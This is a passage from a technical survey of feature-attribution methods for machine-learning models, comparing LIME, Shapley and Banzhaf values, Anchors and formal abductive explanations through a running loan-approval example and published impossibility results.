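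*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) derives a similar representation for a class of methods that includes LIME. Fanale stresses that the weights need not be positive or sum to one, and adds those requirements so that the weights can be read as probabilities. Fanale's own method combines Shapley weights with a LIME-style exponential kernel, which breaks symmetry. For a model that multiplies two features with values 1 and 2, with a baseline of zero and a kernel width of 1, Fanale's formula gives scores of about 0.12 and 0.38, whereas both Shapley values are 1.

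The integral theorem doesn't determine which measure to use, since even bad linear methods have measures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to choose one by maximising recall, the share of a linear model's important features that receive large scores. But recall does not penalise large scores for unimportant features. Under their solution, a method could achieve perfect recall by using the same measure for every feature, which would give all features identical scores. The result is therefore little more than a sanity check, which is how they present it.

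### What each sample does to a LIME score

LIME without feature selection or a penalty is linear, so the same idea applies to it directly, with a sum over perturbed samples in place of the integral. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the formula for images, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derive it for text. If the model's output on sample S rises by 1, the score of feature j changes by

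p(S) · π(S) · [ a + b · (1 if S keeps j, otherwise 0) + c · (number of other features in S) ]

The numbers a, b and c depend on the kernel, the sampler and the number of features, but not on the model. The product p(S) · π(S) is the sample relevance from LIME's loss, and the bracket turns it into a signed effect on one score. In the loan model, every sample is equally likely, and the effect is the kernel weight multiplied by −2.435 + 2.107 · (1 if S keeps j) + 0.546 · (other features kept).

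The table applies this to the postcode's score and adds the corresponding effects for two methods that satisfy the dummy axiom.

| Features kept | LIME's kernel weight | Effect in LIME | Effect in weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | Effect in Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, employment, postcode | 1 | +0.764 | +0.81 | +0.333 |
| income, employment | 0.583 | −0.783 | −0.81 | −0.333 |
| income, postcode | 0.583 | +0.127 | +0.09 | +0.167 |
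| income | 0.057 | −0.108 | −0.09 | −0.167 |
| employment, postcode | 0.583 | +0.127 | +0.09 | +0.167 |
| employment | 0.057 | −0.108 | −0.09 | −0.167 |
| postcode | 0.057 | −0.019 | +0.01 | +0.333 |
| none | about 0 | about 0 | −0.01 | −0.333 |

The model returns 1 only for the samples in the top two rows, so the postcode's LIME score is 0.764 − 0.783, or −0.019. The sample without the postcode has a slightly larger effect than the intact application, although its kernel weight is little more than half as large. Its effect also depends on which feature is being scored, as it adds 0.127 each to income's score and employment's.

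A sample's kernel weight is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a feature's score. Three samples have a weight of 0.583, but one of them has six times as much effect on the postcode's score as either of the others. The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the intact application, yet the application's effect on that score is only a third. In LIME, an approval based on the postcode alone would slightly lower the postcode's score, because it would raise the surrogate's intercept and leave less of the output to attribute to the features.

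Signed effects also show how changing the kernel width can reverse an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. Every sample's kernel weight is positive at both widths, but the balance between positive and negative effects changes.

If a model ignores the postcode, its output is the same for two samples that differ only in the postcode, so the dummy axiom requires their effects to cancel. They do for the weighted Banzhaf and Shapley values. In LIME, each of the four pairs leaves a remainder of 0.019, which is positive for two pairs and negative for the other two. With this kernel and sampler, LIME can therefore give the postcode a score of at most 0.038 in absolute value when the model ignores it and has outputs between 0 and 1. A LIME user could calculate the same kind of limit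 for any other kernel before explaining any predictions.

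## The case for defining relevance as a guarantee about the prediction

An approved applicant who wants to know what secured the loan learns little from limits on LIME's scores. It might be more useful to hear that the lender would approve anyone with the same income and employment, whatever their other details. Formal explainability, a branch of research that gives explanations mathematical guarantees, starts from answers like this. A feature belongs in an explanation if holding it constant helps guarantee the prediction, and a perturbed sample matters if it could prove the explanation wrong.

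### Features that settle the prediction

An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, of a prediction f(x) is a set of features S such that every input that agrees with x on S gets the same prediction. Features outside S take other values instead of going missing, so in the loan model "employment" now indicates whether the applicant has a job. Income and employment together are an abductive explanation of an approval, but income alone is not, because the model refuses an applicant with the same income and no job.

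All three features together also meet the definition, so researchers usually look for a minimal set, one that no longer guarantees the prediction if any feature is dropped. A minimal set never contains a feature that the model ignores, because dropping that feature would leave the guarantee intact. This gives the same protection as the dummy axiom without sample weights. However, there can be several minimal sets. For example, if a lender accepts either a good income or a job, an applicant with both has two one-feature explanations.

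The guarantee covers every possible input, so even one rare exception disqualifies a set. This tends to make abductive explanations long. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider write in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* that exact explanations are often too large for practical use. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, explaining an approval might take six conditions, from account age to citizenship. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30 per cent, might be enough for 98 per cent of the applicants who meet them. People struggle to combine more than four or five interacting facts, so the shorter explanation could well be better.

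A probabilistic explanation allows such exceptions. It needs a distribution over inputs, and its relevance error is

R(S) = P( f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z agrees with x on S )

where z is a random input from that distribution. We can either limit the size of S and minimise the error, or limit the error and minimise the size. Suppose each feature in the loan model keeps the applicant's value independently with probability p.

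| Features fixed | Relevance error | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 − p² | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| postcode | 1 − p² | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| income | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| income, employment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the postcode has no effect, as it should. But at p = 0.9, "you were approved because of your postcode" still has a relevance error of only 0.19, because most nearby applicants are approved anyway. A low relevance error therefore means little until we compare it with the error when nothing is fixed.

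Small probabilistic explanations are also hard to compute. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025), even approximating the smallest one is hard for decision trees, which people usually regard as simple. The paper gives an efficient method for linear models by relaxing the definition slightly.

LIME's inventors had already proposed a heuristic version, called Anchors, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is a rule such as "education is high school or less". Its precision, which equals 1 minus the relevance error, is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same prediction. *MAnchors* (2025) states the aim formally. Among the rules that reach a chosen precision with high probability, Anchors should return the one with the greatest coverage, meaning it applies to the largest region of inputs.

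The software only approximates this aim. It estimates precision by sampling, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that for text the software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage. Koriche and colleagues add that its greedy search is not guaranteed to find a short rule. Its explanations do seem to reach the required precision. In tests on tree ensembles, *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that all Anchors explanations exceeded the default threshold of 0.95, while sufficient reasons computed by a logic-based tool almost always had a precision of 1.

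### What a sample of inputs can guarantee

Someone who can only query a model cannot check every possible input. An obvious fallback is to require the guarantee only within a sample. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, work out what such a method can achieve. Their explainers receive a classifier, a sample of inputs and one input x from that sample, and return one or more sets of feature values. They consider ten axioms, of which six matter most:

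- Feasibility: an explanation contains only feature values that x has.
- Validity: no input in the sample fits the explanation but gets a different prediction.
- Success: every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: if two inputs get different predictions, no possible input fits an explanation of each.
- Irreducibility: dropping any feature from an explanation would make it invalid in the sample.
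- Completeness: the explainer returns every set of x's feature values that is valid in the sample.

Two of the other four are versions of irreducibility and completeness for all possible inputs instead of the sample. The last two are monotonicity, which means that enlarging the sample never removes an explanation, and counter-monotonicity, which means that enlarging it never adds one.

No explainer can satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together. Suppose a lender's sample contains three applicants. The first has a job but a low income and gets a small loan. The second has a high income but no job and gets a secured loan. The third has neither and gets nothing. The job is the only irreducible explanation of the small loan, since nobody else in the sample has a job, and the high income is the only irreducible explanation of the secured loan. A new applicant with a job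 and a high income would fit both explanations, but the model cannot give that person two outcomes.

Amgoud and colleagues show the same conflict in a dataset of 101 zoo animals. Giving milk is enough to identify an antelope as a mammal, and having feathers is enough to identify a crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the two explanations don't rule out an animal that does.

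They credit the original version of this result to a 2023 paper by Leila Amgoud, which proved that minimal explanations from a sample cannot guarantee both success and coherence. In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-Based Explanations*, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023) responded with a family of explainers that each satisfy one of these properties.

The 2024 paper adds four more incompatible sets. The first is feasibility, coherence and completeness. The second is the two axioms about all possible inputs, which conflict because one forbids redundant features and the other requires the explainer to return every valid set, including those with redundant features. The last two combine feasibility, validity, success and irreducibility with either monotonicity or counter-monotonicity.

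The loan model shows why those last two fail. If the sample contains an approved application and a refused one that differs only in income, the irreducible explanation of the approval is income. If we add a refused application that differs from the approved one only in employment, the irreducible explanation becomes income and employment. Enlarging the sample has removed one explanation and added another. Amgoud and colleagues prove that, for axiom sets that include feasibility and validity, every conflict contains one of these five.

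They also identify which explainers satisfy each compatible combination.

| Axioms | Explainers that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, validity | Those that return only sets valid in the sample |
| Feasibility, validity, completeness | The one that returns all sets valid in the sample |
| Feasibility, validity, irreducibility | Those that return only minimal sets valid in the sample |
| Feasibility, success, coherence | Those that choose from a conflict-free collection of valid sets covering the whole sample |

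Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility, because people may have a legal right to an explanation and contradictory explanations are errors. This can make explanations much longer. One method in the coherent family, which keeps only explanations that don't conflict with any other, needs 14 of the 16 features to explain why the antelope is a mammal.

Another coherent method fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample and then explains the tree. Its explanations are much shorter, with milk for the antelope and feathers without milk for the crow. But many trees fit the sample, and Amgoud and colleagues admit that picking one is "essentially an arbitrary choice". The guarantee holds for the tree on every input, but for the original classifier only on the sample. LIME has a similar weakness, since its surrogate may be wrong about inputs that LIME has not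 sampled.

Amgoud and colleagues regard LIME and Anchors as sample-based explainers and trace their errors to the impossibility result. This is convincing for Anchors, whose rules are meant to be sufficient. LIME returns scores, so the result applies to LIME only if someone reads its top features as a sufficient set.

Their validity axiom suggests a different idea of relevance. A sample can refute an explanation only if it fits that explanation, so its relevance depends on the explanation and not just on its distance from x. An applicant without a job provides no evidence about whether income and employment are enough for approval, however similar that applicant is to x in other ways.

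### Short linear explanations that match the prediction

In *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025) extended such guarantees to models that predict numbers. Their 2026 paper covers both classification and regression and combines the idea of relevance used in validity with a preference for nearby inputs.

Each feature is now a condition, coded +1 if it holds and −1 if it does not, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them non-zero, that must satisfy w·x = f(x), meaning that the weighted sum at the input equals the prediction. Koriche and colleagues call this equality anchoring. It is the same as Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy and is unrelated to the Anchors method.

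Weights can convey more than a set of features can. In one example, a customer gets an interest rate of 8 per cent. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes 11. A set containing these two features would not show that the low debt ratio helped the customer.

The explanation treats an input z as equivalent to x if w·z = w·x. This includes every input that agrees with x on the features with non-zero weights. It can include others if contributions cancel. For example, if two features contribute 0.2 and −0.2, changing both leaves the sum unchanged. Relevance error and fidelity error are then

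R(w) = E[ ¼(f(z) − f(x))², given that w·z = w·x ]

F(w) = E[ ¼(w·z − f(z))² ]

If the model outputs −1 for refusal and 1 for approval, the squared difference between two outputs, divided by four, is 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they agree. R is then the probability of a different decision, as before.

Minimising R is NP^PP-hard when the model is a neural network. This is worse than ordinary NP-hardness because an algorithm has to choose which features to use and, for each choice, add up the model's behaviour over exponentially many inputs. Researchers already knew that the version with feature sets was this hard.

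Extending the result to weights takes some work, because a linear explanation can cover several groups of inputs, one for each combination of feature values that gives the right sum. When all inputs are equally likely, these groups have equal probability, so the explanation's error is the average of the groups' errors, and at least one group has an error no higher than that average. Koriche and colleagues use this to replace the weights with a set of fixed feature values. Because those values may differ from x's, they construct models for which the difference doesn't affect the answer.

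Sampling is enough to estimate the relevance error of a given explanation, but the hardness result makes it difficult to find the explanation that minimises it. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, which is much easier to work with, and prove that this also limits the relevance error.

### Why a good fit limits the relevance error

The proof requires the probability of an input z to be proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which z differs from x. A larger σ keeps the samples closer to x, whereas a larger kernel width in LIME does the opposite. Each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so these are the same weights that produce weighted Banzhaf values. At σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely, and at σ = 1 a sample differs from x on about 27 per cent of the features on average.

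Let A be the event that w·z = w·x, meaning that the explanation treats z as equivalent to x.

1. Anchoring ensures that w·x = f(x), so w·z = f(x) for every input in A. The surrogate's squared error at z is therefore the squared difference between f(z) and f(x), and on A the two kinds of error coincide.
2. The fidelity error averages over all inputs, and no input can contribute a negative amount. It is therefore at least as large as the part that comes from A, which gives F ≥ P(A) · R.
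3. If z agrees with x on every feature with a non-zero weight, then z is in A. There are at most k such features, so P(A) ≥ (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

Combining the last two steps gives

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w)

For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1 and about 1.3 at σ = 3.

The loan model shows that the bound can be exact. At σ = 1, each feature keeps its value with probability 0.731. If the explanation may use only one feature, a weight of 1 on income gives the lowest fidelity error, 0.197 (tied with employment). The bound is then 1.368 × 0.197, or 0.269, which equals the relevance error. With two features, the best fit gives income and employment a weight of ½ each. The fidelity error is 0.098 and the bound is 0.184, but the relevance error is zero because the two features determine the decision.

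The second case shows that the bound works in only one direction. A surrogate can be wrong about many applicants who lack a job and still identify exactly what secured this approval. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the fidelity error may therefore miss good explanations.

On real data the bound is often too loose to help. For classification with k = 5 and σ = 1, the fidelity errors of the paper's exact method imply bounds from about 0.51 to 1.09 on eight datasets, while the measured relevance errors range from 0.007 to 0.225. Any bound above 1 is uninformative, since the relevance error is a probability. Estimating the errors from samples adds to the problem in theory. With 100 features, five non-zero weights, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples, although a few thousand were enough in practice. The proof gives a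 reason to expect a good fit to help, but the evidence that these explanations have low relevance errors comes mostly from experiments.

### LIME on the relevance test

Koriche and colleagues tested two ways of finding the weights. The first uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices. With a limit of two minutes per task, it proved its answer optimal on every dataset with up to 69 binary features, but on only 2 of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. Larger tasks may become solvable within that limit, since Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that such solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. The second method alternates between improving the fit and reducing the number of weights to k. It took less than 0.15 seconds even with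 1,652 features, and its explanations were nearly as good as those from the first method.

The main comparison used neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each, five non-zero weights, 5,000 samples and σ = 1. LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method on 13 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on the other, with a median 1.3 times as high. On a credit approval dataset, its relevance error was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the exact method. The errors vary widely between inputs, so the consistent direction across datasets is more convincing than the gap on any one of them.

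More detailed tests on four of the datasets, covering income, reoffending, house prices and student performance, gave similar results. For σ from 0 to 1.75, LIME's relevance error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored methods. LIME's error remained higher even when it had a thousand times as many samples as the anchored methods. On the income and reoffending data, LIME did no better with 100,000 samples than with 500.

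Koriche and colleagues designed their distribution, constraints and error measure together, which favours their own methods. LIME's designers wanted a surrogate that fits well near the input, and by that standard LIME did best on most of the datasets. LIME also ran with default settings on samples already concentrated near the input. If those settings included its usual kernel, closeness counted twice. This probably made little difference, since LIME's fidelity errors were so low.

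A more serious limitation is that relevance error barely depends on the scores. Weights fitted to data rarely cancel exactly, so the inputs that count as equivalent under an explanation are usually just those that agree with x on the selected features. Doubling the weight on income, or reversing its sign, would usually leave the relevance error unchanged. The experiments therefore show that the anchored methods select better sets of features for securing a prediction, but not that the weights on those features are more accurate.

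This also weakens Koriche and colleagues' reason for leaving out Anchors, which is that it returns a feature set instead of a linear function. The error measure hardly distinguishes between the two. Anchors also searches directly for high precision, so it would have been a harder baseline to beat than LIME on the classification datasets.

### What the match at the input costs

LIME's surrogate failed to match the prediction in all 160 tasks. The average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across the datasets, and in 7 of the 80 classification tasks it exceeded 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to this mismatch and say that no amount of data can fix it.

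LIME's mismatch with the prediction cannot directly cause the difference in relevance error. A surrogate's constant term is the same for every input, so it cancels in the condition w·z = w·x. We could make LIME match the prediction by adding a constant, and its relevance error would not change. The difference must come from which features the methods select. Requiring a match during fitting can change that selection, but a test of this would have to vary only that constraint.

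The first step of the proof fails without anchoring. On the dataset with 1,652 features, LIME's relevance error was 5.22 times its fidelity error, which exceeds the allowed factor of 4.8. The ratio never exceeded 1.95 for the anchored methods.

Matching the prediction makes the overall fit worse. On that dataset, the exact method's fidelity error was 0.018, twice LIME's 0.009. Across all the tasks, LIME's advantage in fidelity rose with the size of its mismatch (correlation 0.92). An applicant who wants the scores to account for the decision might accept the worse fit, but an auditor studying how the model treats similar applicants has less reason to.

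Anchoring can also violate the dummy axiom. If we fit the loan model at σ = 1 with a constant and all three features, and require a match at the input, the postcode gets a weight of 0.047. Without that requirement, the weights are 0.731 for income, 0.731 for employment and 0 for the postcode. The requirement changes every weight a little, including the postcode's. A tighter limit on the number of non-zero weights would remove the postcode here, but removing it would not lower the relevance error, because fixing an irrelevant feature does not raise that error.

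LIME's users can avoid this cost by fitting the surrogate without the constraint and adjusting only the constant afterwards. In a least-squares fit with a free constant, the errors average zero, so closing a gap of size g at the input raises the fidelity error by exactly g²/4. The adjusted surrogate matches the prediction, and the proof then gives

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · (F + g²/4)

where F is the fidelity error before the adjustment and k counts the selected features without the constant. For this to hold, LIME would have to draw its samples from the Hamming distribution and weight them equally, or choose a kernel and sampler with the same product. In the loan model at σ = 1, the adjustment raises the fidelity error from 0.039 to 0.044 and guarantees a relevance error of at most 0.082. The postcode keeps its score of zero.

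## The case against treating axioms as a justification

So far, we have treated a score of zero for the postcode as an advantage of a method. The dummy axiom requires this score only if removing the postcode never changes the value function v. But v also depends on how we replace removed features, so removing a feature that the model never uses can still change v.

### Many Shapley values for one model

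Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and ignores the postcode. Half of its applicants have a high income, and they are exactly the ones who live in the city centre. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of this form to compare two ways of removing a feature. Marginal removal draws the missing value from all applicants. Conditional removal draws it only from applicants who match on the remaining features.

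| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, income kept | 1 | 1 |
| v, postcode kept | 0.5 | 1 |
| v, both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of postcode | 0 | 0.25 |

With conditional removal, the income can be inferred from the postcode, so the postcode gets half the credit. All four Shapley axioms hold in both columns. Better sample weights would not help, because conditional removal makes the two features interchangeable in v. Any method that satisfies symmetry, including LIME, must then give them equal scores, so it can give the postcode zero only if it also gives income zero.

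Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that choices like this one make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason to prefer a particular method. The linear model they fitted to data on diabetes patients used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional removal breaks down when few people share exact values. If nobody else in the data has this patient's exact age, blood pressure or weight, then keeping any one feature leaves only the patient. The first feature in each random order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. One remedy is to count people as matching if their values are close enough. They tried cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different scores, and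 had no principled way to choose. LIME's kernel width poses much the same problem, but here the free number is hidden inside v.

Their complaint that conditional removal violates linearity is weaker. Their example scores each of two models on only the column it uses, but scores the sum of the models on both columns. If both columns count as features throughout, the second column scores 11.25 in one model, 2 in the other and 13.25 in the sum, as linearity requires.

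Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however income and postcode are causally related in the outside world. To find out what the income field does, we set it and let the other fields vary as they usually do. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this definition is wrong and that SHAP should be defined with marginal removal instead.

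But marginal removal has its own problem, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If one column is the product of two others, replacing it independently creates inputs that could never occur. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, yet its outputs on them affect the scores. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the unrealistic samples, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The attack also works on LIME.

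Conditional removal, however, can reveal that a lender is using a proxy, as in redlining. An applicant who asks whether the model uses the postcode needs marginal removal, while an auditor who asks whether decisions vary with the postcode can use conditional removal. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) offers a compromise that drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If we assume that income determines where people live, income gets the full 0.5 even with conditional removal. If we assume the reverse, the postcode gets it. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the user's causal knowledge a significant limitation.

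The best reply to the whole objection is to state axioms for the model instead of for v, as Sundararajan and Najmi do. Their Baseline Shapley method replaces every removed feature with its value in one chosen baseline input. They add two axioms to the usual ones. Changing a feature's units must not change its score, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its score. They show that only Baseline Shapley satisfies all of these axioms.

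These axioms settle how to build v once we have a baseline, but they are not the only reasonable list. If we replace the second new axiom with proportionality, the unique answer becomes Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients on a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. If a model cubes the sum of two features with values 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46.

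It is also not always clear that we want an axiom to hold for the model. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for a high income and one for a job, and 30 per cent of applicants have a high income and 90 per cent have a job. Compared with the average applicant, someone with both gets 0.7 points from income and 0.1 from employment. Sundararajan and Najmi count cases like this as violations of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues find the result sensible, because a high income is rarer and so explains more of why this applicant scores above average. They seem to be right if the question is why the applicant differs from the average, and efficiency with an average baseline already presupposes that question.

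### Dividing money and explaining a prediction

Efficiency is an obvious requirement when people divide money, because every euro has to go to someone. In their critique *Feature Importance* (2023), statisticians ask why importance scores should also add up to a fixed total, especially when features interact. Kumar and colleagues add that when the total is fixed, copying a column can change the scores, much as splitting one did.

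For example, suppose that approval requires a high income and a job, that half of all applicants have each, and that the two are independent. Income and employment both score 0.375. If the lender records income twice, as a monthly and an annual figure, conditional removal raises employment to 0.417 and gives each income column 0.167, or 0.333 together. Banzhaf values, which give up efficiency, help only partly, because they keep the combined income score at 0.375 but raise employment to 0.438. Marginal removal solves the problem if the model ignores the second column, but not in general if it uses both.

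People also don't usually explain an event by dividing it among its causes. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with an additive split. But the Shapley value does fairly well here, since it gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation only 1/6. The number itself is still odd, because few people would say that the temperature was two thirds of the reason.

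Efficiency is easier to defend when the output is in units that people care about, as in Molnar's valuation of a flat. The statisticians' question, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?", is harder to answer when the value measures a variable's importance in a statistical model as a whole, which is their subject.

Kumar and colleagues raise a different objection to additivity, the part of linearity about sums. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games has no particular meaning. Their main example is a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Removing any feature makes the average output zero, so each of d features scores 1/d of the prediction. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and both score 0.5, although adding 1 to the first would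 raise the output by only 0.1 and adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

LIME would not do better. The value function is zero for every subset except the full one, so any kernel that depends only on the number of features kept gives equal scores. Equal scores are correct in one sense, because removing either feature reduces the expected output to zero.

Kumar and colleagues also show why we might want additivity. Without it, a rule could divide the total equally among all the features that make any difference. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but if a model adds 0.3 for income and 0.5 for employment, both would score 0.4. They concede that additivity seems necessary if the scores are to mean anything for additive models. Someone who still objects to additivity can derive the Shapley value through Young's theorem, which uses consistency instead. Objecting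 to additivity is therefore not enough to reject the Shapley value, although the product example remains a problem for anyone who wants to know what to change.

The axioms may also work against feature selection, as Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) show with toy counterexamples in *Shapley values for feature selection*. A duplicated column illustrates how this can happen. Suppose income explains 60 per cent of the variation in repayment, a copy of income explains the same 60 per cent, and employment explains a separate 20 per cent. The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 20. Keeping the top two features means keeping income and its copy, which together explain 60 per cent, whereas income and employment would explain 80.

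Sarpong and Commey conclude from Fryer and colleagues' work that the game has to match the statistical objective. This is a fair reply, because nobody has to select features by their Shapley values. But giving a refused applicant only the two reasons with the highest Shapley values also selects features this way, and both reasons could give the same information. There is also no equally strong set of axioms for choosing features directly. *Explaining by Removing* finds analogues of symmetry and the dummy axiom for methods that select a set of features, but none of efficiency or additivity, and the analogues do not single out one method.

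### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Kumar and colleagues give a simple model in which a positive score is misleading. The output is 2 − (x − 1)², and the single feature x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and, because the average output is 0, a score of 2. That person might think a higher x would raise the output, but the output is already at its maximum.

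Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turn this kind of example into a theorem about every method that is complete (their word for efficient) and linear. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and has to decide whether the model has some property close to the input, such as an output that rises with income. Two assumptions are needed:

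- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so that behaviour near the input places little restriction on behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The baseline inputs are not all inside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

According to the theorem, if a test uses only the scores, its worst-case chance of correctly answering yes and its worst-case chance of correctly answering no add up to at most 1. A coin flip achieves a total of 1 without using the scores.

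A model with one feature, income, illustrates the proof. Completeness makes income's score equal to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Suppose two lenders' models both output 0.6 for an applicant who earns €40,000, but near that income the output rises with income in lender A's model and falls in lender B's. We can adjust both models at much higher and lower incomes until each has an average output of 0.5 over the baselines. Income then scores 0.1 in both models, so a test based on the score can't distinguish them. If the test returns "rising" with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q.

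With several features, the same construction works when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then score each feature by its function's value at the input minus that function's average, so the score may not reveal how the model behaves locally in that feature. Ordinary linearity alone does not guarantee this, because a linear method could add the model's slope to one score and subtract it from another, which would reveal the slope and keep the total correct. The dummy axiom rules this out. For SHAP, the result covers only the version with marginal removal.

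The theorem does not cover LIME. The longer version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), classes it in an appendix as a method that is not complete and linear. But the same argument can still apply to LIME. Tabular LIME with its default bins compares the average output inside the input's bin with the average outside it. Lenders A and B could differ within €1,000 of the applicant's income and still match on both averages, so the scores would again be identical. The construction needs a score that depends on outputs far from the region in question, and completeness is only one way to get that.

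A local surrogate can avoid the problem if nearly all its sample relevance falls inside that region and the outputs are bounded, because outputs elsewhere then barely affect the score. Dropping completeness makes this possible, but LIME doesn't do this by default.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model about it. To learn whether an extra €1,000 would help, the applicant can ask the lender to run the model with that amount added. For a question about similar applications in general, the lender can run the model on many of them and count how often the answer is yes. Bilodeau and colleagues find that this simple approach can outperform more complex attribution methods.

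Defenders of SHAP can reply that the theorem concerns the worst case. If an auditor knows that a model is linear and that an applicant's income is above average, a positive score for income does show that the output rises with income. They can also reply that SHAP was meant to account for a prediction, not to forecast the effect of changing it. Both replies are correct, but the second rules out many of the ways people use SHAP. SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows what people cannot learn from its scores as a result. It does not show what Sarpong and Commey claim in their introduction, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

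### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can mislead people about the prediction being explained. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features non-zero scores, give relevant features zero, and rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

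*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) includes a classifier that can be restated as a lender's rule. The lender flags an application for review if it arrives online and exactly one of three documents is missing. An applicant applies online with all three documents and is not flagged. The three documents together guarantee this outcome, but no two of them do. Applying online adds nothing to the guarantee, so it is irrelevant.

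To compute the scores, let v be the share of applications the lender flags when the features in S match the applicant's and coin flips decide the others. With r documents undecided, the chance that exactly one is missing is r/2ʳ, and not knowing whether the application is online halves it. The table gives the resulting scores for several weightings.

| Weighting | Applied online | Each document |
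|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.211 | −0.070 |
| Shapley | 0.172 | −0.120 |
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | 0.147 | −0.248 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 0.068 | −0.384 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −0.5 |

The irrelevant feature has a larger effect than any document when effect is measured by Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) uses the same construction with any number of documents from three up.

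The lower rows show that the failure shrinks as the weights concentrate on samples close to the input, which this debate has mostly overlooked. This happens because the online channel matters only when a document is missing, and fewer samples near this applicant have a missing document. LIME's heuristic kernel gets the ranking right here, while the Shapley kernel gets it wrong. But very local weights can also fail. If either a good income or a job is enough for approval and the applicant has both, leave-one-out gives both features zero, although both are relevant.

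One reply is that the Shapley values are correct but answer a different question. The model does use the online channel, so the dummy axiom does not require a score of zero, and the score of 0.172 means that applying online raises the chance of a flag on average when information arrives in random order. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that no such meaning could stop the scores from misleading human decision-makers. It also points out that earlier advocates had promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". That phrase is ambiguous, because the online channel influences the model but not this applicant's result once the documents are in. Users who took the promise to be about individual results have a legitimate complaint.

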